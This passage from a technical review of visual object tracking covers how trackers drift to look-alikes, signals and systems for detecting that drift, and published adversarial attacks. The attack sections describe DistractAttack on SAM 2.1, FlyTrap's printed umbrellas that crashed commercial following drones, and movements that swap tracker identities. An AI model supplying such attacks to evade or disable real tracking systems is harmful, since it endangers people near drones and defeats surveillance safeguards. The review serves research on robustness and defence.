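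Keeping the three best candidates is also a closed-set choice. If the target never returns, the best candidates from later frames may all be look-alikes, and SAM 3 would use their masks as reliable examples of the target. The rule that worked for Kargın's statues might help, since it accepts a candidate only if it scores clearly higher than the next-best individual. In a video, the system would first have to work out which candidates in different frames are the same individual. Otherwise, it would treat two good views of the target as different individuals competing for the match.

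## Whether a tracker can detect its own drift

Freezing the target description, widening the search and re-prompting the tracker help only at the right time, so the system needs a way to detect that it has lost the target. After an identity switch like the one between the two crossing runners, a check that uses only the current match, movement and shape will miss the error.

The switch itself is easier to detect. For a few frames, both runners are plausible matches or one covers the other, which disturbs some of the numbers the tracker computes. Those numbers often return to normal once the tracker is following the wrong runner, so a detector has its best chance shortly before and during the switch.

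### Signals in the score map

The simplest sign of drift is a drop in the peak, the highest value on the score map, but a convincing look-alike keeps the peak high. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) describes a tracker that lost a fast-moving sheep while the peak stayed high, and an alarm based on the peak never went off.

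Other signals measure how sharply the peak stands out. The peak-to-sidelobe ratio is (peak − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores outside a small area around the peak. The average peak-to-correlation energy (APCE) uses the whole map:

APCE = (peak − minimum)² / average of (score − minimum)².

A third option is to divide the height of the second-highest peak by that of the highest. Suppose SiamFC's map of 289 positions is 0 everywhere except for a patch of nine positions around each runner, where the score is 0.9:

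| In the search region | Peak | Second peak ÷ peak | APCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0.9 | 0 | 32 |
| Both runners | 0.9 | 1 | 16 |
| Only the distractor | 0.9 | 0 | 32 |

The peak never changes. The other two signals change while both runners are in the search region, but they don't show which runner the tracker is following, and they return to normal when the target leaves the region. In a herd of zebras, the second peak might be high for the whole video even if the tracker never switches animals.

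Typical scores differ between videos, so Monroy Muñoz and colleagues also divide the peak by its average over the last ten frames. In the sheep video this ratio fell several times, and these drops built up evidence of a failure. But the ratio can miss a slow decline. If the peak falls by 1% per frame, the ratio stays at about 0.955, just above their tolerance of 0.95, even though the peak halves within 69 frames.

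Gradual failures are common enough for researchers to count them separately. *A Theory-grounded Hybrid Neural Network Integrating Complementary Estimation Mechanisms* (2026) classes a failure as instantaneous drift if the predicted location moves much farther than the target does and the IoU drops sharply. It classes other failures as accumulative drift, in which the prediction gradually slides off the target. This classification requires the target's true location, so it can be used to analyse failures afterwards but not to detect them live.

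### Signals in the outline and the path

A sudden change in the mask's area can mean that the mask has jumped to another object or spread onto a neighbour. But when the mask jumps between two runners of the same size, its area changes only if one runner partly hides the other during the jump. The area can also change while the mask is still on the target, for example when the target turns sideways or the camera zooms.

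In 2010, Kalal and colleagues proposed forward-backward consistency, which detects tracking failures by checking the tracker's path. The tracker runs forwards through a number of frames, then backwards through the same frames from where it ended. The error is the distance between where the forward run started and where the backward run ends.

In the crossing example, the tracker starts on the target at 100 pixels in frame 0 and is on the distractor at 120 pixels in frame 15. If it then runs backwards to frame 0, it should stay on the distractor, which is nearer the camera and never hidden, and end at 180 pixels. The 80-pixel error from its starting position reveals the switch. The check works only if it goes back to a frame before the switch. A check that runs from frame 15 to frame 21 and back follows the distractor both ways and gives an error of zero.

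### Candidate masks and attention

SAM 2 proposes three masks per frame, and their disagreement is another signal:

D = 1 − average IoU over all pairs of masks.

If two masks cover the target with an IoU of 0.9 and the third covers the other runner, the three pairs have IoUs of 0.9, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.3, so D = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Once all three masks are on the other runner, D falls back to about 0.1. DAM4SAM uses a similar comparison of masks to choose frames for its memory.

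In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in SAM 2.1 on ten randomly chosen videos while preparing an attack on the tracker. They also measured the share of the mask decoder's attention that fell outside the target. Both measures rose as the tracker's confidence that an object was present fell. In a separate run on deliberately altered video, attention began to spread to other regions before the mask visibly failed, so this spread would be an early warning.

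Ten videos is a small sample, and the altered video may not represent ordinary failures. A bigger limitation is that Gebremedhin and colleagues plotted both signals against the tracker's confidence, not whether it was right. The plots therefore show that the signals accompany low confidence, which a tracker can already measure directly, but not whether either signal rises when the tracker is confident and wrong. A live system also has to use its own mask to determine what is outside the target, so after a switch it would count attention to the distractor as attention to the target.

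### How well the signals work together

A larger test does compare such signals with real failures. In *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation*, Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built VIGIL, a system that monitors and corrects a tracker. They counted a frame as a failure if the mask's IoU with a visible target was below 0.5, or if the tracker drew a mask when the target was absent.

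The table gives each signal's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failing frame as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The results cover SA-V, a varied set of videos, and SeCVOS, whose videos contain scene cuts. SeC is a model related to SAM 2.1, with a retrained memory.

| Signal | SAM 3, SA-V | SAM 3, SeCVOS | SeC, SA-V |
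|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted IoU of the mask | 0.835 | 0.763 | 0.752 |
| Similarity to the target's first view | 0.826 | 0.780 | 0.816 |
| Agreement with a mask drawn from the first frame alone | 0.824 | 0.714 | 0.844 |
| Backward check on the first frame | 0.764 | 0.665 | 0.802 |
| Agreement among the three masks | 0.820 | 0.753 | 0.748 |
| All signals combined | 0.868 | 0.799 | 0.878 |

The combined score also includes the estimated probability that the target is present and the average confidence over recent frames, neither of which is shown. Combining the signals helps, but only a little for SAM 3. For SeC, whose own confidence is less reliable, comparing the mask with the first frame helps more.

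In the backward check, SAM 3 tries to find the target in the first frame using only its memory of the current frame. This was the weakest signal of drift for SAM 3, perhaps because a tracker that has switched to the wrong runner will still find the right one if he is the only runner in the first frame.

These scores cover all failures in which the tracker drew a mask, including bad outlines and drift to the background. They could be much lower for switches to close look-alikes, which Bundele and colleagues don't report separately for these signals.

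VIGIL's detector adds up evidence over time:

1. It converts the signals into two discrepancy scores between 0 and 1, and starts an episode when the one based on confidence and similarity to the first view reaches 0.06.
2. In each frame it takes the larger of the two scores, subtracts 0.15 and adds any positive remainder to a running total.
3. It requests an inspection once the total reaches 3, provided that the mask's area has jumped during the episode (by about 22% upwards or 18% downwards) and the current frame still looks suspicious.
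4. If the tracker draws no mask, a separate check every half second tests whether it still finds some sign of the target.

A discrepancy of 0.45 adds 0.30 per frame, so the total reaches 3 after ten frames. A discrepancy of 0.10 adds nothing, so a tracker that has settled on a close look-alike can follow it indefinitely without triggering an inspection.

On SA-V, 44% of the detector's inspection requests came during a failure, and the detector caught 86% of the failures that lasted at least a second. If the same number of inspections had been evenly spaced, 13% would have come during a failure, and they would have caught 74% of those failures. On SeCVOS, however, evenly spaced inspections caught 91% of failures, more than the detector's 76%. Requesting an inspection whenever the tracker's confidence fell below a threshold took at least 1.7 times as many requests as the detector to catch the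 same number of failures with a visible mask.

The median delay on SA-V was a single frame. A total of 3 normally takes at least four frames to build up, so in many cases the evidence probably began to accumulate before the failure. That fits the idea that the time around the switch is the most informative. On average across three benchmarks, dropping the requirement for a jump in area caught 7 percentage points more failures but led to 40% more requests.

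### Limiting false alarms

The thresholds above come from trial and error. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues instead use a statistical test that limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole video. It starts at X = 1 and multiplies X in every frame by

1 + λ(ε − M),

where M is a measure of tracking quality between 0 and 1, ε is the lowest acceptable quality and λ determines how strongly the test reacts. It raises an alarm when X reaches 1/α. With ε = 0.5, λ = 1 and α = 0.1, a quality of 0.2 multiplies X by 1.3, so the alarm goes off after nine frames. A quality of 0.9 multiplies X by 0.6 and pushes it back down. If the expected quality never drops below ε, the probability of an alarm at any point in the video is at most α, here 10%.

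In tests with two older trackers, including SiamFC, the false-alarm rate stayed within this limit on four benchmarks. The average delay was 26 to 45 frames on OTB-100 and 102 to 178 frames, or up to six seconds, on LaSOT. But these tests calculated M from the target's true location, which a tracker in use doesn't have. If M is the tracker's own peak score, the guarantee applies only to that score, so the test can work as designed while the tracker follows a distractor.

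Conformal prediction also limits false alarms by setting the threshold from examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to calculate an error score for each of n new examples, sort the scores and use the 1 − α quantile as the threshold. For a tracker, one could take the highest suspicion score from each of 100 successfully tracked videos. With α = 5%, the threshold would be the 96th score in ascending order, and at most 5% of new successful videos should exceed it.

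*SAFE* (2025) applies a version of this method to robots that follow written instructions, using a learned failure predictor and a threshold that varies during the task. The guarantee requires the new tasks to be exchangeable with the calibration tasks, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a similar detector but treats its false-alarm rate as approximate, because the detector omits the small correction for a limited number of examples (the step from the 95th to the 96th value above).

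Neither approach guarantees that the detector will catch a failure. A look-alike that gets ordinary scores stays below any threshold based on successful tracking.

### Bringing in a second opinion

A separate model can compare the tracked object with the original target instead of relying on the tracker's scores. *When Trackers Fail* (Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes Dual-Agent, a system that adds two vision-language models to SAM 3. The first model, the verifier, receives two early images with the target correctly marked, four later ones with the tracker's boxes, and the current frame. It is instructed to find the target before looking at the tracker's box. If the verifier finds an error, the second model proposes a new location.

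On SeCVOS, when the target was visible, 76.8% of the errors the verifier reported were real, but it caught only 60.0% of the actual errors. The system's 1,360 checks led to 88 corrections, of which 67 improved tracking and 19 made it worse.

The checks also depend on the tracker's confidence. Dual-Agent runs the verifier when the target is hidden, when it reappears or when confidence fluctuates, and skips it whenever confidence exceeds 0.7. The published threshold for fluctuation is a variance of 0.15 over four frames. Two frames at 0.9 followed by two at 0.1 give a variance of 0.16, but a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 gives at most about 0.02. Taken literally, only a collapse in confidence meets the threshold, so the verifier doesn't run when the tracker confidently switches to a look-alike.

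VIGIL uses one smaller model to both check and correct the tracker, and this model can zoom in on parts of the frame. Some of its training examples come in pairs with identical frames and tracker masks but different pictures of the target, so the same mask is right in one example and wrong in the other. This prevents the model from judging the tracker by the current frame alone.

Bundele and colleagues tested whether this worked by showing the model the same two visible objects twice, with a different one as the target each time. The model passed only if it chose correctly both times. In the hardest tests, the objects were of the same kind, and position and size pointed to the wrong one. On these tests, training on the paired examples raised the pass rate from 46.8% to 58.4%, compared with 25% for independent guesses.

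### Calling a second tracker when the first is unsure

Another possibility is to call a stronger tracker only for difficult passages. Holmberg (2026), in *Selective Mask Propagation for Multi-Object Tracking*, does this for trackers that follow many people at once. Such a tracker calculates the cost of assigning each detected person to each existing track. For a detection j that it has assigned to track i*, the margin is

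m = (lowest cost of assigning j to any other track) − (cost of assigning j to i*).

If a detection costs 0.18 for one track and 0.43 for the next-best, the margin is 0.25 and the choice is clear. If the costs are 0.525 and 0.530, the margin is 0.005 and the choice is close to a coin toss. The system then works as follows:

1. A margin below 0.05 opens a window of frames for closer inspection. So does a person's return after a gap, since the tracker may have given the old track to someone else.
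2. The system goes back to an earlier frame in which the person was clearly separate from everyone else, and SAM 3 follows the person's mask forwards from there.
3. When the people have separated again and the mask has stayed inside one person's box for several frames, the system checks which track that box belongs to.
4. If it is a different track from the one at the start, the system swaps the identities. If the result is unclear or confirms the first tracker, nothing changes.

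On DanceTrack's validation videos, this raised HOTA by 6.2 to 8.0 points for three different trackers. With one of the trackers, opening more windows by raising the threshold from 0.010 to 0.025 increased the gain from 5.9 to 8.1 points. Raising the threshold to 0.050 found five more swaps but didn't improve HOTA further.

The extra work left the first tracker's output unchanged in 74.5% of windows on DanceTrack and 94.7% on SportsMOT, a collection of team-sports videos. An unnecessary window uses computing time but does no other harm unless SAM 3 switches to the wrong person.

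A small margin shows only that the tracker's choice was uncertain. If the tracker ranks the wrong dancer clearly first, the margin is large and doesn't open a window. The method also relies on following everyone, and a tracker with a single target has no second track to compare. It corrects identities after the fact, so a live system would already have acted on the wrong ones.

### Most alarms can be false

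Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose drift starts in one frame out of 1,000, and a detector flags 95% of those frames but also 2% of all the others. In 100,000 frames, a little over an hour of video at 25 frames per second, drift starts 100 times:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drift starts | 100 | 95 |
| No drift starts | 99,900 | 1,998 |
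| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or 4.5%, are true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%. It therefore matters whether a published rate applies to frames or to whole videos. A rate of 2% per frame produces about 30 false alarms in a video of 1,500 frames. With a limit of 5% per video, at least 95 out of 100 successfully tracked videos have no false alarms.

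Drift that lasts is easier to catch, because the detector gets many chances and a late alarm still counts. Even then, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the tracker fails. Evenly spaced inspections suggest that the tracker failed in about 13% of frames on SA-V. VIGIL's precision was 44%, so it was about five times as likely to request an inspection in a failing frame as in a correct one. In easier footage where only 1% of frames fail, about 5% of the same detector's requests would be correct.

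A second check can remove many false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms in the example but only 5% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alarms remain, so 46% are true. This assumes the two checks' errors are independent. If both use features that don't distinguish the two runners, the second check adds little.

### What to do after an alarm

Freezing updates is the safest response when many alarms are false, because the tracker misses only a few new views of the target. The trackers by Videnović and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues already limit the influence of doubtful frames without an alarm. However, freezing doesn't return the tracker to its target, and it preserves any distractor already in the description.

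Widening the search region can bring a lost target back inside it, but the tracker still has to distinguish the target from any look-alikes there that fit the same description.

Reporting the target as absent at least warns the user, but it can also withhold many correct locations. If the tracker in the example did this for one frame after every alarm, it would withhold about 2,000 locations to avoid 95 wrong ones. The VOTS contest gives developers little reason to try this, because reporting absence can't raise Q unless the target really is absent, and a false alarm loses the whole score for that frame.

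Asking the user is the best way to settle who the target is, but nobody would keep answering at the example's rate of 31 alarms per minute. Asking therefore only makes sense for a few alarms that have passed other checks.

Restarting the tracker from a corrected location can undo an identity switch, but it causes one if the correction is wrong. SAM 3 had been right in 17 of the 88 cases that Dual-Agent corrected on SeCVOS, and its average IoU in those 17 fell from 0.961 to 0.026. VIGIL therefore corrects the tracker only if its model assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to its verdict that the tracker is wrong. On SA-V, SAM 3 alone scored 84.4 (the average of mask overlap and outline accuracy, in percent). Applying every proposed correction lowered the score to 81.3, while applying only the confident ones raised it to 85.6.

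### Which drift is detectable

Drift to the background should be easiest to detect, because grass or a wall seldom resembles the target for long. A switch between two visible objects is also detectable for a while, because it can produce a second peak, disagreement among the masks, or a path that leads back to the wrong place. A detector has to use this evidence promptly or keep a record from before the switch.

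A tracker has less evidence of a switch that happens while the target is absent. If the target walks out of view and a similar person walks in later, the two are never candidates at the same time, and the newcomer has no earlier path that could show he is someone else. The tracker can still compare him with the target in the first frame, which works if the two differ in some way that the tracker's features preserve.

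If the look-alike produces the same scores, outline and path as the target would, the tracker can't detect the drift by combining those signals. Any rule that raises an alarm when the tracker follows the look-alike would also raise one when it follows the target. Telling them apart then requires new information, such as a closer view of a race number, a second camera that saw where the target went, or an answer from the user.

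A model can choose the wrong target even after zooming in. In one of VIGIL's failures, the target was a zebra foal hidden behind an adult. The model zoomed in, found only adults and restarted the tracker on one of them. An inspection 31 seconds later returned the tracker to the foal.

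## Attacks that make a tracker follow the wrong object

When a tracker switches to a look-alike in ordinary footage, it is hard to tell why, because lighting, motion and crowding all change at once. Attacks make the cause easier to isolate, because researchers can run a tracker, make a small change to the video or the scene, and run it again. The main finding is that a brief attack is often enough to keep a tracker on the wrong object, because the tracker's own predictions and updates then sustain the error.

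### A few frames are enough

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, presented the first attack on multi-object tracking for self-driving cars. Tracking tolerates missed detections because, with typical settings, the tracker keeps a car on record for 60 frames after the detector loses it. An attacker would have to hide the car for all 60 frames to erase it. But misplacing the car's box in two or three frames was usually enough to mislead the tracker. The Kalman filter treated the shift as real movement and kept predicting it after the images had returned to normal, so a parked car could seem to pull out into the road for two seconds. Jia and colleagues tested this only on recorded video, using 20 clips they had selected as suitable.

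In *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked trackers at moments when two pedestrians overlapped. Altering about four frames made the tracker lose the right person in 90% to 96% of cases. In their main example, the two people kept each other's track numbers until the end of the video, because the tracker kept updating its description of each person with the other's appearance. Even in the unaltered video, the appearance scores favoured the wrong person at one point, but the tracker stayed correct, presumably because it also used position.

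The high success rates include more than swaps because Lin and colleagues counted any case in which a person lost their original track number. Newer trackers with long-term memories have a similar weakness. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports an experiment that made the stored descriptions of different objects almost equally similar to one another, so the tracker could no longer use its memory to tell them apart.

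### DistractAttack

Gebremedhin and colleagues developed DistractAttack, which steers SAM 2.1 towards look-alikes already in the scene. It makes small changes to the image that weaken the target's features and favour regions that SAM 2.1 already partly confuses with the target. They tested it on 104 clips of 100 frames each, altering either every frame or only the first:

| Video | Q | Robustness | DRE | NRE |
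|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.68% | 0.42% |
| Every frame altered | 0.420 | 0.734 | 10.83% | 15.77% |
| Only the first frame altered | 0.076 | 0.250 | 9.28% | 65.73% |

SAM 2.1 probably did much better on the unaltered clips than on DiDi because DiDi's videos are far longer.

Altering only the first frame made SAM 2.1 lose the visible target far more often than altering every frame did, but a smaller share of these failures were wrong locations. With every frame altered, SAM 2.1 lost the target in 27% of frames and reported a wrong location in about two fifths of those. With only the first frame altered, it lost the target in 75% of frames. It reported a wrong location in about an eighth of those and reported the target as absent in the rest.

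The first frame matters so much because SAM 2 keeps it in memory for the whole video. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) calls this stored frame a permanent anchor. If an attack alters only this frame, and its features no longer describe the target, the tracker can't match them to the target in later frames. Often nothing else matches well either, so the tracker returns an empty mask. When every frame contains the same alteration, the stored and new frames probably still resemble each other enough for the tracker to follow something. The alteration also makes the tracker favour the look-alikes in each new frame.

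Many safeguards against drift, such as DTPTrack's fixed reliance on the first frame, depend on that frame being correct, so they leave the tracker with few ways to correct an error in it.

The look-alikes' contribution is less clear. A version of the attack that only suppressed the target, without steering the tracker elsewhere, raised DRE to just 2.78% when applied to every frame. Steering therefore causes much of the drift, but Gebremedhin and colleagues don't report how much of that drift ended on a look-alike and how much on the background.

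They also compared 44 clips from videos chosen for their distractors with 60 from more general collections. When every frame was altered, average Q was almost the same in the two groups (0.41 and 0.43), so the attack doesn't need an obvious look-alike. The clips chosen for distractors had a higher DRE (14.7% against 8.0%) and a lower NRE (12.2% against 18.4%). A tracker that loses its target may tend to follow a look-alike when there is one and report absence when there isn't. However, most of the difference in DRE comes from the underwater clips (18.4%) and the GOT-10k clips (4.5%). The LaSOT clips chosen for their distractors had about the same DRE as the clips from LaSOT's extension.

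### Defences against DistractAttack

Trackers designed to handle distractors did only a little better. When every frame was altered, DAM4SAM and SAM2Long resisted attack slightly better than the other SAM 2.1 variants, and SAMURAI's performance degraded most. When only the first frame was altered, DAM4SAM again resisted best but still degraded sharply, which is unsurprising because it also keeps the first frame in memory.

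Gebremedhin and colleagues also adapted two existing defences. One, Robust-SAM, retrains a small part of the network on altered videos. The other gives stored frames less influence if the tracker was less confident about them. The team prepared a new attack against each defended model, which is a stricter test than reusing the old one:

| Defence | Q, every frame altered | Q, first frame altered |
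|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.076 |
| Less weight for doubtful frames | 0.476 | 0.101 |
| Robust-SAM | 0.515 | 0.129 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.133 |

Together, the defences recovered about 27% of the lost Q when every frame was altered, and DRE fell from 10.83% to 8.45%. When only the first frame was altered, they recovered less than 8% of the lost Q. DRE fell from 9.28% to 4.51%, but the tracker still reported a visible target as absent in 55% of frames.

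The team suggests that a stronger defence may have to estimate whether each stored frame shows the right object before using it. That would be difficult if the first frame is wrong, because the others are usually judged against it.

### FlyTrap

An attack can also work through an object in front of the camera. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used umbrellas with printed patterns to attack drones that follow people. These drones usually maintain their distance by keeping the person's box the same size in the image. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so if the tracker's box shrinks to half its height, the drone flies closer until it is half as far away. The pattern made the tracker settle on a small area of the umbrella with high confidence, so the drone approached.

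This is closer to the problem of internal distractors than to an identity switch. The tracker's box is still roughly where the person is, but it is the wrong size, and the drone uses the box's size to control its distance. A benchmark that counts any overlap as success might not record a failure.

Xie and colleagues first tested four tracking models whose details they knew, on a drone they had built themselves. For safety, someone carried the drone forward until the box returned to its original size. Patterns designed to keep working at close range brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial with the two models they were made for. Simpler patterns never brought it that close. The team also reports that the drone always ended up within nine metres, the range of a net gun, but this is weak evidence because the trials started only six to twelve metres away.

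They then tested three commercial drones whose software they did not know, flying each one ten times. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting from 12 metres, came within nine metres in six flights and within six metres in three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which normally follow a person at about two metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Only one of the patterns worked on these drones, and it contained a shape resembling a standing person. A plain black umbrella had no effect, so hiding the person wasn't enough to cause the failure.

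The team did not propose a new defence but tested three existing ones that check whether the tracker's output is plausible:

- PercepGuard checks whether the box has the shape and movement of a pedestrian's. It raised an alarm for 60.7% of the basic attacks, but for only 2.8% after the team had adapted the attack to it.
- VOGUES compares the tracker's output with that of a separate detector and a program that estimates body pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4% after adaptation. It also raised an alarm for 66.3% of cases with an ordinary umbrella, so it could not separate the attack from harmless use.
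- VisionGuard looks for unexpected changes in the drone's own motion. In a simulated flight, it missed the attack at every threshold tested.

Xie and colleagues also considered training on attacked images and using methods that guarantee correct output despite small changes to an image. Most of these defences were developed for classifying images and don't transfer easily to tracking. One defence made for trackers cleans each image before the tracker uses it, but it is too slow for a drone, so Xie and colleagues call for faster methods. According to UC Irvine (2026), the team reported the weaknesses to DJI and HoverAir. The university notes that such an attack could help criminals evade police drones, but also help stalking victims stop drones that are following them.

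### What the attacker has to know

Attackers with full access to the model get the strongest results. DistractAttack uses SAM 2.1's code, weights and internal signals. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), an earlier attack on SAM 2, and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026), an attack on SAM 3, also assume access to the open-source model. That assumption is realistic for a product that uses one of these models unchanged. But an attacker would also have to alter the video before it reaches the tracker, which is much harder with a live camera than with a stored file.

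An attack can sometimes work on a model it was not made for. Gebremedhin and colleagues prepared DistractAttack on one SAM 2.1 variant and applied it unchanged to others. Q fell to between 0.447 and 0.642 with every frame altered, and to between 0.076 and 0.192 with only the first frame altered. The variants differ mainly in how they manage memory or choose masks, so the result shows that better memory rules don't remove the weakness. Because they all use the same network, it doesn't show that the attack would work on an unrelated tracker.

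FlyTrap transferred much less well between networks. In digital tests, the patterns designed for close range had an average success rate of 53.6% against the models they were made for and 4.0% against the others. For the simpler patterns, the rates were 33.9% and 13.1%. The commercial flights show that even limited transfer can be enough to crash a drone, although most of the patterns failed on systems the team had not studied.

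### How much attacks reveal about ordinary failure

Attack success rates are a poor estimate of how often trackers fail in normal use, because an attacker searches for the most harmful change, which ordinary noise is unlikely to produce. When Lin and colleagues added random noise that was stronger than the attack, ByteTrack lost the right person in only 4% to 5% of cases, compared with 90% to 95% under attack.

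Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, tested whether one person could pass their track number to another just by moving in a certain way, without anyone altering the images. When two people are close together and one moves unexpectedly, each can end up nearer to the other's predicted position than to their own. Swapping their track numbers then gives the better overall match, so the tracker swaps them even though it has detected both people perfectly.

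In simulations, the attack always succeeded against SORT, a simple tracker whose workings the attacker knew, and in 45% to 93% of trials against five others. People then tried it on foot, without knowing which tracker was in use. For comparison, the team filmed pairs of people whose paths crossed in ordinary ways. The table shows how often a track number moved to the wrong person, averaged over three camera set-ups:

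| Tracker | Similar clothes, attack | Similar clothes, ordinary | Different clothes, attack | Different clothes, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 33% | 13% | 32% | 12% |
| ByteTrack | 33% | 13% | 28% | 10% |
| OC-SORT | 34% | 7% | 34% | 8% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 40% | 15% | 25% | 9% |
| BoT-SORT | 21% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| StrongSORT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these trackers sometimes made the same mistake without an attack, and deliberate movement made it about two to six times as common. The rates without an attack cover only crossing paths, so they would be lower for footage in general. Different clothes reduced errors in the last three trackers, which use appearance, but made little difference to the first three, which ignored appearance in these tests.

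StrongSORT's good results suggest that trackers can avoid this weakness. Wang and colleagues attribute the results to its more adaptable motion model, although StrongSORT was the slowest tracker they tested. They suggest adding depth sensors or more cameras. They also warn that tuning a tracker to expect strange movements could cause more identity switches in normal use.

Relying mainly on appearance didn't help either. DeepSORT, which uses motion only to rule out unlikely matches, transferred identities in 22.5% to 30% of ordinary crossings, even when the two people wore different clothes. When two people overlap, the box around one also contains part of the other, so the tracker can confuse their appearances even without an attack.

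## What happens when a robot or agent acts on the wrong object

A robot's mistakes change what its camera records next. If it turns towards the wrong person, the intended target moves to the edge of the picture and then out of it. A tracker running on recorded video can't affect the footage, so its target often stays in the picture and the tracker may find it again.

### The closed loop

Suppose a robot follows someone from two metres away, using a camera that covers 45 degrees to each side. A second person in similar clothes crosses in front of the target, and the tracker switches to that person. The two then walk apart at 1.2 metres per second, the target to the left and the distractor to the right.

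1. The tracker reports the distractor's position, slightly right of centre.
2. The robot's controller tries to keep the tracked person in the middle of the picture, so it turns the robot to the right.
3. The turn pushes the target further left in the picture, in addition to the distance he has walked.
4. The target leaves the picture. The tracker now has one candidate, in the middle of the search region and at the right distance.
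5. The robot drives after the distractor. After a few metres, a wall or a crowd may hide the target even if the robot turns around.

After t seconds, each person is arctan(0.6t) away from the point where they met, as seen from the robot. If the camera keeps still, that is also the target's angle from the centre of the picture. If the camera turns with the distractor, the angle doubles:

| Seconds after they part | Camera keeps still | Camera follows the distractor |
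|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17° | 33° |
| 0.7 | 23° | 46° (out of view) |
| 1.0 | 31° | 62° |
| 1.7 | 46° (out of view) | 91° |

Turning therefore cuts the time the tracker has to detect its mistake from 1.7 seconds to 0.7. After that, the robot receives the same kind of picture it would if it were following the right person. Most of the warning signs described earlier, such as a second peak in the score map, appear only when both people are in view.

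Pixellot's football cameras largely avoid this problem because they film the whole field regardless of what the software is following. That may be why the camera in Inverness kept finding the ball again.

### Following a target among distractors

In active visual tracking, the tracker also controls the camera. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2021) observed in *Towards Distraction-Robust Active Visual Tracking* that once a tracker follows a false target, the true one rarely comes back into view. They used this observation to train a better tracker in a simulated game where the target and several distractors work together to mislead it.

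Let d(target) be the target's distance from its ideal place in front of the tracker, and d(distractor) the same for a distractor. The rewards are:

- tracker: 1 − d(target)
- target: d(target) − 1
- each distractor: d(target) − 1 − d(distractor).

A distractor therefore gets the most reward when the target is far away and the distractor stands exactly where the target should be, as happens after an identity switch. The game also penalises collisions. Without that penalty, the distractors learned to surround the tracker and block its way instead of confusing it.

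Zhong and colleagues first trained a "teacher" that received every agent's true position, then trained the tracker to copy the teacher's movements from camera images alone. The teacher followed the target in at least 98% of trials, even though distractors were often in view. The tracker followed it in 54% of trials with four randomly walking distractors and 44% with two that had learned to mislead it. Since the teacher steered well, most of the tracker's failures must come from misinterpreting the images.

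Performance depended heavily on the type of distractor used in training. A version trained only with randomly walking people did almost as well among random walkers (53%) but succeeded in 8% of trials against the trained distractors.

Later trackers have improved on these results. The next table gives success rates on Gym-UnrealCV, a simulated test in which the distractors look identical to the target and each trial lasts up to 500 steps.

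| Tracker | Target alone | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| AD-VAT | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| DiMP with a controller | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Zhong and colleagues' tracker | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| EVT | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| TrackVLA | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| TrackVLA++ | 1.00 | 0.92 |

*TrackVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports all of these rates except the last, which comes from *TrackVLA++* (2025). Each rate is based on 100 trials, so the two best trackers differ by one trial.

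TrackVLA is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Wang and colleagues argue that separate modules for recognition and steering pass their errors to each other, so they trained one network for both. Half of its 1.7 million training samples are questions about videos, many of which require it to describe people or tell them apart. In a test with pictures of two people it had never seen, TrackVLA chose the right one 80.7% of the time, compared with 62.3% when trained without those questions.

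The same team built a harder benchmark, EVT-Bench, with 100 simulated people in 804 indoor scenes. It has three tasks, each with 1,405 test episodes:

- Single-target tracking uses simple instructions such as "Follow the person".
- Distracted tracking adds other people and describes the target in detail, for example as a light-skinned man in a black suit with a white belt.
- Ambiguity tracking adds people who look identical to the target, with instructions such as "Follow the first person you see".

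| TrackVLA on EVT-Bench (%) | Single target | Distracted | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.1 | 57.6 | 50.2 |
| Time spent tracking correctly | 78.6 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| Collisions | 1.65 | 5.80 | 17.1 |

Identical people seem to make the task only slightly harder than similar ones do, and the difference may not come from trouble recognizing the target. TrackVLA tracked the target for about the same share of the time in both tasks, but its collision rate was three times as high with identical people. *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (2026) defines the collision rate as the share of episodes that end because the robot ran into the target, and these collisions could account for the whole drop in success. It defines success by the robot's position at the end of the episode, so a robot that follows a stranger for a while and then returns to the target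 can still succeed.

TrackVLA++ raised success in distracted tracking to 74.0%, 16 points above TrackVLA. *TRACE* (2026) reports that the benchmark's published scoring program carries information over from one episode to the next, and that fixing this changes the distracted and ambiguity scores by several points. Small differences between papers therefore mean little on this benchmark, but the 16-point gain is probably too large for this error to explain.

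### Robot arms that reach for the wrong thing

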